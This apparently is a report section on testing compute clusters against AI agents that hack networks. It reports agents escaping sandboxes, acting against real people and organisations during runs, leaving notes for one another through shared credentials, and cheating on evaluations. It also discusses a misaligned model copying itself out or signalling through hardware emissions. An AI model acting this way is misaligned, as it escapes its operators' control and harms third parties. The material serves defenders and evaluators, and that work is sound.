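The most important omission is a security team. Nobody was watching the alerts, so the runs don't show whether the models could have avoided detection or kept their access after a response began. The run times give a rough idea of how quickly a team would have had to act. All 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra took more than five hours, so a team that found and fully evicted the intruder within five hours would have stopped them all, provided the model could not have worked faster under pressure. Mandiant's median time to notice an intruder, 14 days,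 would have been too slow to stop any of them.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC responded the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). But the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that do not meet the government's basic security standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable, though detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

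The NCSC's first priority is to disconnect from the internet anything that does not need it. In a cluster, this means keeping the access zone small. The NCSC wants organisations to patch whatever remains exposed within hours rather than days, and to replace or remove old systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. It also recommends passkeys wherever possible, particularly for privileged and remote access. It considers any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier to be probably out of date.

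The NCSC also expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027. AISI's measurements support this. Leading open models performed as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. If the shorter lag holds, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will reproduce the largest recent jumps, so the date could be later.

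### Why Irregular's results look different

In September 2026, Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target, while AISI found that the same model broke into a hardened network every time. Both findings can be correct.

Part of the explanation is that the organisations attacked different targets. Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, tests the model against current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Each challenge covers one product or device, and the model fails if it cannot find a way through it. In a network, the model can choose among many products and the connections between them. Suppose a network has 40 components and each has an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that the model can find and use. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95^40, or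 87%, even though the model would fail, on average, against 95% of the components if it were tested on each separately.

Systems described as "hardened" also vary widely. Zero Energy followed many good practices, while the makers of some widely used products have spent years removing flaws under constant attack. In one of Irregular's successful challenges, Astra ran its own code inside a browser whose content sandbox the testers had turned off. Irregular notes that an attacker would ordinarily need another flaw to escape that sandbox. However, Astra escaped a browser's sandbox in OpenAI's day-long test, so the amount of effort may also explain some of the difference.

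Irregular also ran tests closer to AISI's. On CyScenarioBench, which uses multi-stage attacks, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from Sol's 27%, and it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. On short exercises in attacking networks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 94%. The two models would have looked nearly equal on the short exercises alone, and the larger gap on the longer scenarios is what one would expect if small gains in reliability add up over many steps.

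Zero Energy better shows a cluster operator what an intruder with a foothold could do, while FrontierCyber better shows how well one carefully maintained component might withstand attack. Irregular's result is somewhat reassuring for a laboratory that protects its weights with a small, heavily tested gateway, but one that depends on 40 ordinary products all being configured correctly should expect an outcome more like AISI's.

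### Tests with live defenders

Neither result shows how the agent would fare against people trying to remove it. The RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that useful assessments will probably need active defenders, because models have outgrown the simpler settings. It adds that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the result depends on the defenders' skill. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but Zero Energy still had no security team.

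An operator testing its own cluster already employs the defenders, so it can start with a simple estimate of how they would respond. It runs the attacking agent without interference and records every alert with its time. It then replays the alerts to the on-call team at their original pace and notes when the team would have cut the agent off. If the team would have done so at hour three and the agent reached the weights at hour nine, the defence would probably have worked.

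The replay cannot show how an agent would react to losing an account, so the operator also needs some live runs in which staff may revoke credentials and disconnect machines. The agent should know that staff can do this, because an agent with no reason to hide will make detection look too easy. At least one exercise should start at night or on a weekend, when Hugging Face's alerts failed to reach anyone.

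### Building a safe copy of the cluster

An operator should test an attacking agent in a separate copy of the cluster, with the same software and settings but no real data, and not in the production cluster. In July, AISI ran a routine comparison of two ranges, testing seven models over 122 runs. During these runs, some agents took action against real people and organisations.

The copy must have its own identity provider and signing keys, so that a token forged there will not work elsewhere. The software that calls the model should run outside the copy and send commands in, so the copy needs no outgoing connections. Staff should also remove employees' names and internal documents from the copy. When AISI put an agent in a sandbox on its research platform, the agent worked out the institute's name and an operator's identity despite the countermeasures. Someone must watch each run and have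 the authority to stop it if the agent touches anything outside its targets.

A test copy of the cluster with 20 workers will not contain the one badly configured machine among 10,000 in production. So the operator also needs software that compares every production machine with the tested configuration and reports any difference.

The result also depends on the model. A model with ordinary safeguards may refuse to attack, and the operator could mistake the refusal for a strong defence. The operator needs either approved access to a less restricted model or an open model, which will usually be some months behind the most capable models.

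### Starting positions, goals and budget

Zero Energy's configuration error shows why each starting position needs its own runs. Four are enough for a first test of a typical cluster.

| Starting position | What the agent receives | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Addresses of the login machines and web portal | Run a command on any login machine |
| Account holder | An ordinary researcher's login | Read another project's dummy checkpoint |
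| Workload | A command line in an agent sandbox | Connect to a test server outside the sandbox |
| Intruder on a worker | Root on one worker | Forge an administrator's token |

If the agent's goal is to read something, the operator should put a new random string in the target location before each run. The agent can then prove success only by getting the string, and cannot remember it from an earlier run. If the goal is an action, the target system should record it. Simultaneous runs must not share storage, or one agent could leave notes for the others, as OpenAI's agents did on the package mirror.

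Someone also has to check how the agent succeeded, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that takes the string from the scoring program has revealed only a flaw in the test, but an unexpected route through the cluster is the most valuable kind of discovery.

Finding out why an agent failed is just as important. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure gave little evidence about industrial systems. The operator can test whether an agent's failures are informative by planting a known weakness in a few runs. If the agent misses, for example, a service account with obviously excessive permissions, its failures in the other runs are little evidence that the cluster is secure. The operator should also record intermediate milestones, because an agent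 that always stops one step short of the weights is much more worrying than one that never leaves its sandbox.

Each run's budget should match what the expected attacker can spend. If the cap is too low, attacks that would have succeeded count as failures. GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, so if AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have missed at least six of the model's 11 successes. Runs should last several days, or until the agent has made no progress for a long period. If each run costs about as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run, 30 runs from each of the four positions would cost around $20,000 in model use. Failed runs may cost more, since they use the whole budget.

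### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks useful but belongs to no person or program. It might be an SSH key in a home directory, a cloud key in a configuration file or a token in the secrets store. It grants no access, and any attempt to use it sets off an alarm. Since no legitimate program uses it, there are almost no false alarms, so software can safely and immediately isolate the machine that made the attempt.

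Suppose an intruder on a worker finds 15 credentials, 12 of which are decoys. If it cannot tell them apart, it has a 20% chance of trying a real one first. If it faces the same choice on three machines in a row, its chance of avoiding every decoy is 0.2³, or 0.8%. An automated attacker normally benefits from trying many credentials quickly, but here doing so makes it more likely to be caught.

An agent may well learn to recognize decoys. A key that nobody has used for a year, with a name like "admin-backup", might look suspicious to a model that has read about them. The operator should therefore tell the agent in half the runs that decoys exist, and compare how often it sets them off with and without the warning. The operator should also measure the time from the alarm to the moment the agent loses access. If 12 good decoys catch the agent in minute 40 but the lock-out takes six hours, the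 operator needs a faster response more than better decoys.

### What a dozen runs can prove

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs don't mean that it would always succeed. Let p be its true success rate on Zero Energy. If the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p^12. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

If the true rate were below about 78%, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time, so we can be 95% confident that the rate is at least that high. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11, the bound is 76%.

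An operator hopes for the opposite result, with no successes at all. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is known as the rule of three. After 30 failed runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, and after 100 it could be as high as 3%. For 12 runs, the approximation gives 25% and the exact formula gives 22%.

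These limits are weak protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly. At the bound, (1 − p)^n is 5% by definition, so an attacker who makes as many attempts as the operator made could have a 95% chance of at least one success. A hundred failed test runs therefore cannot rule out that an attacker with a hundred attempts would almost certainly get in. To be 95% confident that m attempts have no more than a 5% chance of success between them, the operator needs

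n = m × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58m

failed runs. For an attacker with 100 attempts, that is about 5,800 runs, or nearly $1 million at $168 each.

Testing each stage of an attack separately gives more information for the money. Suppose an intruder has to get from a sandbox to a worker, from there to a storage account, and from there to the signing key. The operator makes 30 runs from the start of each stage, and the agent succeeds in 12, six and three of them. The estimated chance of completing the whole route in one attempt is

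0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.008

or 0.8%. A test of the whole route would need about 370 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success, while this one takes 90. It also shows that the last stage is the hardest. The estimate assumes that an agent does as well from a prepared starting point as it would after fighting its way there.

All these calculations describe repeated runs of one model on one network. Twelve runs on Zero Energy sample only that network, so the 78% figure is not a precise estimate for any other network. Three runs on each of five networks built by different teams would have given operators more information about networks in general. An operator testing its own cluster already has the network it cares about, but it should vary the model and the instructions, because 30 runs of one model may all overlook the same route.

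The operator should set the number of test runs, or at least the rule for stopping, in advance. A team that stops as soon as it sees a reassuring streak of failed attacks will overestimate its security. AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues testing where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

When nearly every run succeeds, the time to success is a more useful measure than the success rate. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the newer one took about a third as long. An operator can likewise measure a new control by how much it delays the agent. A microVM that raises the median time from four hours to 30 hours may give the security team enough time to respond, even if the agent still gets through in every run.

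### Why an old pass expires

A network that withstands an AI attacker can fail against the same model if the model is allowed to use more tokens. AISI limits its short cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 was fully reliable on five of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt.

Attacks are also becoming cheaper, which has the same effect as giving attackers a larger budget. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the same money buys about two and a half times as many solves.

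New models make old results obsolete even faster. If the operator of a network like Zero Energy had tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the network would have passed. By November it would have failed in every run, although nobody had weakened it. Two versions of Mythos Preview also gave different results within weeks, so a model's name isn't a reliable guide to how it will perform.

An operator should record the exact model version, budget, tools, instructions, starting position and cluster configuration with every result. A few runs from each starting position after every major model release or configuration change will show whether any attack has become easier. If one run succeeds where 30 failed before, the old bound on the attacker's success rate no longer applies, and the operator should close the route it used before paying for more runs.

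## Judging whether a cluster is secure enough

Tests with an AI attacker cover a few models, a few starting positions and one configuration. Whoever decides to put valuable model weights on a cluster also has to judge everything the tests left out, including the loyalty of the staff and the firmware in the network cards. The usual standard for this judgment is RAND's scale of five security levels.

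### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024), the report that introduced the scale, drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors for stealing model weights. Fifteen involve running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, or undermining or bypassing the access control system. The other 23 include bribery, wiretaps, tampered equipment and armed break-ins, which login checks cannot stop.

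RAND also sorted attackers into five groups by their resources, and experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each group, from 1 to 5. A defence generally belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it blocks, and each level includes every control from the levels below it. Eight vectors scored 1 for amateurs, criminals and insiders but higher for states, so a cluster that faces no state attackers can do without defences against those vectors.

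| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the access control it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A few roles with limited permissions, a second factor by text message or app, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Hardware keys for every sensitive action, a log that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two people to approve sensitive code, at most 20 people able to copy the weights |
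| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, at least 24 hours to review changes to the weights' interface |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, no way to recover a lost key |

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that one at SL5, the top level, "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

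The limit on outgoing data at SL4 shows how restrictive the upper levels become. RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves in a year to about 5% of the weights' size. For two terabytes of weights, that is 100 gigabytes, or about 25 kilobits per second, enough to send text to roughly 15 people at once. A company could serve more customers from many separate copies, each with its own limit, but an intruder in 20 of them could take a different twentieth of the weights from each and have the whole model within a year. RAND also warns that compressed weights, or only part of a model, may be enough for an attacker, and calls for more research on where to set the limit.

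SL3 requires two independent security layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. A layer is independent only if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed, so four controls that run on the same Linux kernel would count as one layer. If any layer fails in testing, RAND treats the whole system as having failed.

AI intruders don't fit RAND's scale well because it assumes that an attacker's skill, money, spies and physical access increase together. RAND associates large stocks of zero-days with the state groups that SL4 is meant to stop. GPT-6 Astra found and combined several zero-days in a browser in 29 hours, but it has no people or equipment near the building. An assessor should therefore choose a level separately for each category of attack. A cluster might need SL4 protection for its software and credentials but only SL2 for its physical security. This works only if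 no state is also interested in the cluster, because, as RAND points out, strength in one category does not make up for gaps in another.

The benchmarks are also dated. SL3 allows seven days to install critical updates on production systems, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now wants organisations to patch exposed systems within hours. RAND's scores are for a single operation against an average technology company in 2024, rather than for repeated attempts.

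### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, wants AI laboratories to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft of requirements, with contributions from senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which means it keeps the catalogue's text, fills in blanks and adds guidance. For example, control AC-3(2) requires two people to authorise certain actions but lets each organisation decide which ones. The overlay applies this control to operations on protected models and their keys. For any operation on weights, one of the two people must be a custodian, someone who has passed the strictest of five levels of vetting. Software must enforce the two-person rule, for instance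 by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

Each accelerator that handles protected weights must also authenticate before another accelerator sends it data. It must use an identity key from the factory to prove what firmware it is running. The server around it is not involved in the check, so an intruder with root on that server should be unable to fake the result.

Weights stay in enclaves, isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. Only signed code that has passed testing may run there, and researchers cannot open a notebook there. Experiments that AI models write and run take place elsewhere on the network, in confined environments. At least two custodians must be present whenever anyone works in a room that houses this equipment.

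Thiergart and colleagues started with the controls that take longest to prepare, because a laboratory cannot add them in an emergency. Chipmakers must build in security features before they finalise a design, so buyers must request them years ahead. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation still depends on the server's processor, and Nvidia's threat model excludes physical attacks. The draft leaves most ordinary controls to existing standards and later versions, so a laboratory that met all its requirements would still fall short of SL5.

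The draft counts a misaligned or compromised model as an insider, which might sabotage research or copy itself out of the cluster. It has no set of controls designed for that threat, because defences against states largely overlap with defences against models. Bandwidth limits and signed code do work the same way against both. Shielded racks also help, since a model might be able to signal to the outside by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions. The overlap is much weaker for controls on staff. Background checks and non-disclosure agreements have no obvious equivalent for a model, and two human approvers may be relying on code, a review and a log summary that the model wrote.

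### NIST's overlay for large clusters

Most operators are not aiming for SL5, so the overlay of 60 controls that Guo and colleagues wrote for NIST is a more realistic place to start. It builds on NIST's moderate baseline, a set of controls for systems whose compromise would do serious but not catastrophic harm.

*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft, listed 287 controls from the baseline and added a limit on simultaneous sessions. It gave cluster-specific guidance on account management and multifactor login, but operators had only the catalogue's general text on failed logins and on managing passwords and keys. Guo and colleagues also warned that a cluster shared between tenants may need its own overlay, and any cluster that runs untrusted agents beside researchers' jobs is shared in this way. Early in the year, NIST (2026)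 was separately outlining overlays for AI systems, assuming that an organisation already has the moderate baseline in place.

The moderate baseline may well be enough for a university cluster, but it is only the minimum for a cluster that holds a laboratory's best model, because nobody can reverse the theft of the model's weights.

### Where the laboratories stand

Outsiders have mostly had to guess at laboratories' security levels. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart noted that they were not public and estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, while a few might have had some SL4 measures and others were far behind. Two months later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gave a lower estimate, with no company at SL3. The two estimates are compatible if laboratories had adopted many but not all SL3 measures, since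 a level requires the full set.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the scale to research ideas and covered 44 attack vectors. A short conversation can give away an idea, so a cluster's access controls protect ideas less well than they protect weights. RAND said only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

Outside audits may soon replace some of this guesswork. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies will choose auditors before they know the minimum standards for their internal controls, which are not due until the end of January 2027. Illinois has gone further with a binding law, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the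 Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

An annual audit can go out of date long before the next one, as a pass on Zero Energy would have. Audits will also be more informative if the auditor chooses which machines and accounts to examine and the operator hands over the results of its failed tests as well as its successful ones.

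### Can a laboratory keep a state out?

The SL5 Task Force thinks a laboratory can reach the top security level and keep innovating, provided it starts now. Its plan applies the strictest rules only inside the enclaves and lets researchers work more freely on the rest of the isolated network. RAND's design for an inference data centre relies on similar simplification. Some of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 even thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker.

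Others told RAND that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Some security practitioners say companies would never accept the isolation and supply-chain rules, and would instead adopt something weaker and call it equivalent.

Strong security places heavy demands on a laboratory. At SL4, a laboratory needs a security team of about 100 people who can overrule its product managers. The SL5 draft bars network connections between enclaves, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart acknowledged in 2025 that compartmentalising information as governments do would reduce laboratories' productivity too much, and that few engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

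Whether a laboratory can bear these costs depends on how it plans to use the weights. An enclave for internal work on one model, with few users and no customers, looks achievable if suitable accelerators arrive in time. Serving that model to millions of people looks unrealistic with present technology, and Thiergart listed as an open question whether a laboratory at SL5 could run finished models at all. Nobody has demonstrated either arrangement against a determined state, so both assessments rest mostly on judgement.

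All the written levels can also be criticized for measuring compliance more than resistance to intruders. In a checklist for model weights, RAND tells operators to restrict access by role and privilege. A cluster with the five harmless grants described earlier could meet that requirement even though an intruder in a notebook could become its administrator. Similarly, SL1 forbids staff to share accounts, but the rule does not mention programs, and OpenAI's agents left one another messages through a credential that many workloads shared.

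RAND largely accepts this point and says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The SL5 draft lets a laboratory's own security chief accredit its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether that provides meaningful assurance. The criticism seems strongest for access control, where one wrong permission can undo hundreds of correct ones. Levels are still useful for budgeting and spotting omissions, but an assessor also needs a way to reason about a particular cluster.

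### Writing the judgement as an argument

An assessor can write an assurance argument, which starts with a claim about what an intruder cannot do. The assessor then lists the evidence for the claim, the assumptions that the evidence depends on, and the findings that would invalidate the claim.

In the claim "a workload on this cluster cannot obtain administrator access", "workload" means any code in a sandbox or training job. "Administrator access" must include root on a management machine, control of a server's management controller and the ability to sign tokens, as well as the administrator role in Kubernetes. Otherwise an intruder who stole the signing key would not count as having administrator access.

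A workload could become an administrator in four ways, and the argument has to rule out each of them.

| What the argument must show | Evidence | Main assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chain of permissions leads to administrator | A graph search after every change | The graph includes every permission | An account whose powers the graph omits |
| No workload can read an administrator's credential or a signing key | Signing keys in a hardware module, scans of storage and logs | The scanner recognises every kind of credential | One working credential within reach |
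| No workload can break through to the management plane | Failed attacks by a strong model, network rules tested from a worker | The model is as able as the real attacker | An escape, or a newly published flaw in the hypervisor |
| No person or service will act for the workload | A list of every service it can reach, and what each can do | Administrators never run code that a workload wrote | A reachable service that passes on requests with its own permissions |

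RAND's 38 attack vectors are useful for checking that the four rows are complete. A supply-chain attack, for example, belongs in the last row if a workload can alter a package that an administrator's computer later installs.

The assessor should fill in the last column before collecting evidence, because people tend to explain away awkward findings once they have a schedule to keep. If such a finding had been listed in advance, OpenAI's staff might have stopped the run after the scan on 27 June 2026.

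### A small cluster, worked through

Suppose a laboratory has 20 workers and two administrators. Sixteen of the workers run training jobs in containers, and the other four run AI agents in microVMs. An assessor goes through the rows one by one.

**Permissions.** The search finds no path from the agents' sandboxes, which have no service account token. But the monitoring program on every worker can read all the cluster's secrets, including an administrator's token. A training job that escaped its container could use that permission, and only the kernel it shares with the worker prevents the escape. After the operator gives the monitoring program a separate identity on each worker, limited to that worker's measurements, a second search finds no path.

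**Credentials.** A scan of shared storage finds an administrator's SSH key in an old backup, and the key still works. This alone refutes the claim. The operator revokes the key, but the nightly backup would copy its replacement too, so the operator also moves administrators' files to separate storage, replaces their other keys and scans again.

**Isolation.** The laboratory pays for 30 attacks that start in a microVM and aim for root on a worker, and another 30 that start with root on a worker and aim for administrator access. All 60 fail. By the formula from the previous section, each stage could still have a success rate of up to 9.5%. If the stages are independent, the chance of passing both in one attempt is at most

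0.095 × 0.095 ≈ 0.009

or 0.9%. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.

**Requests on the workload's behalf.** The sandboxes can reach only a storage gateway and a package mirror, and the part of the mirror that serves them has no internet connection. It is harder to test whether an administrator might paste an agent's suggested command into a terminal. The assessor records as an assumption that no administrator will do this, and the laboratory bans the practice.

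The evidence does not justify the word "cannot". If the laboratory stopped all its agents after ten attempts, the tests would rule out a chance higher than about 9% that any attempt succeeds. But in a rehearsal, staff take ten minutes to stop the agents, and in that time an agent in each of 200 sandboxes could make an attempt. For 200 attempts, the tests rule out only a chance higher than 84%. The true chance may be far lower, but the laboratory has no evidence that it is.

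It could run fewer agents at once, write software that pauses every sandbox at the first alarm, or pay for more tests. Lowering the limit for 200 attempts to 5% would take about 186 failed attacks on each of the two stages. Those 372 attacks would cost about $62,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy. These figures assume the stages are independent, so the assessor should look for anything they share, such as a kernel flaw that would help an intruder with both.

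Until then, the assessor can approve the cluster for ten agents at a time if the laboratory stops them all after the first round of attempts. The laboratory needs to reassess the row on isolation when it introduces a more capable model, and the row on requests when it adds a new service, so it can usually repeat part of the assessment instead of all of it.
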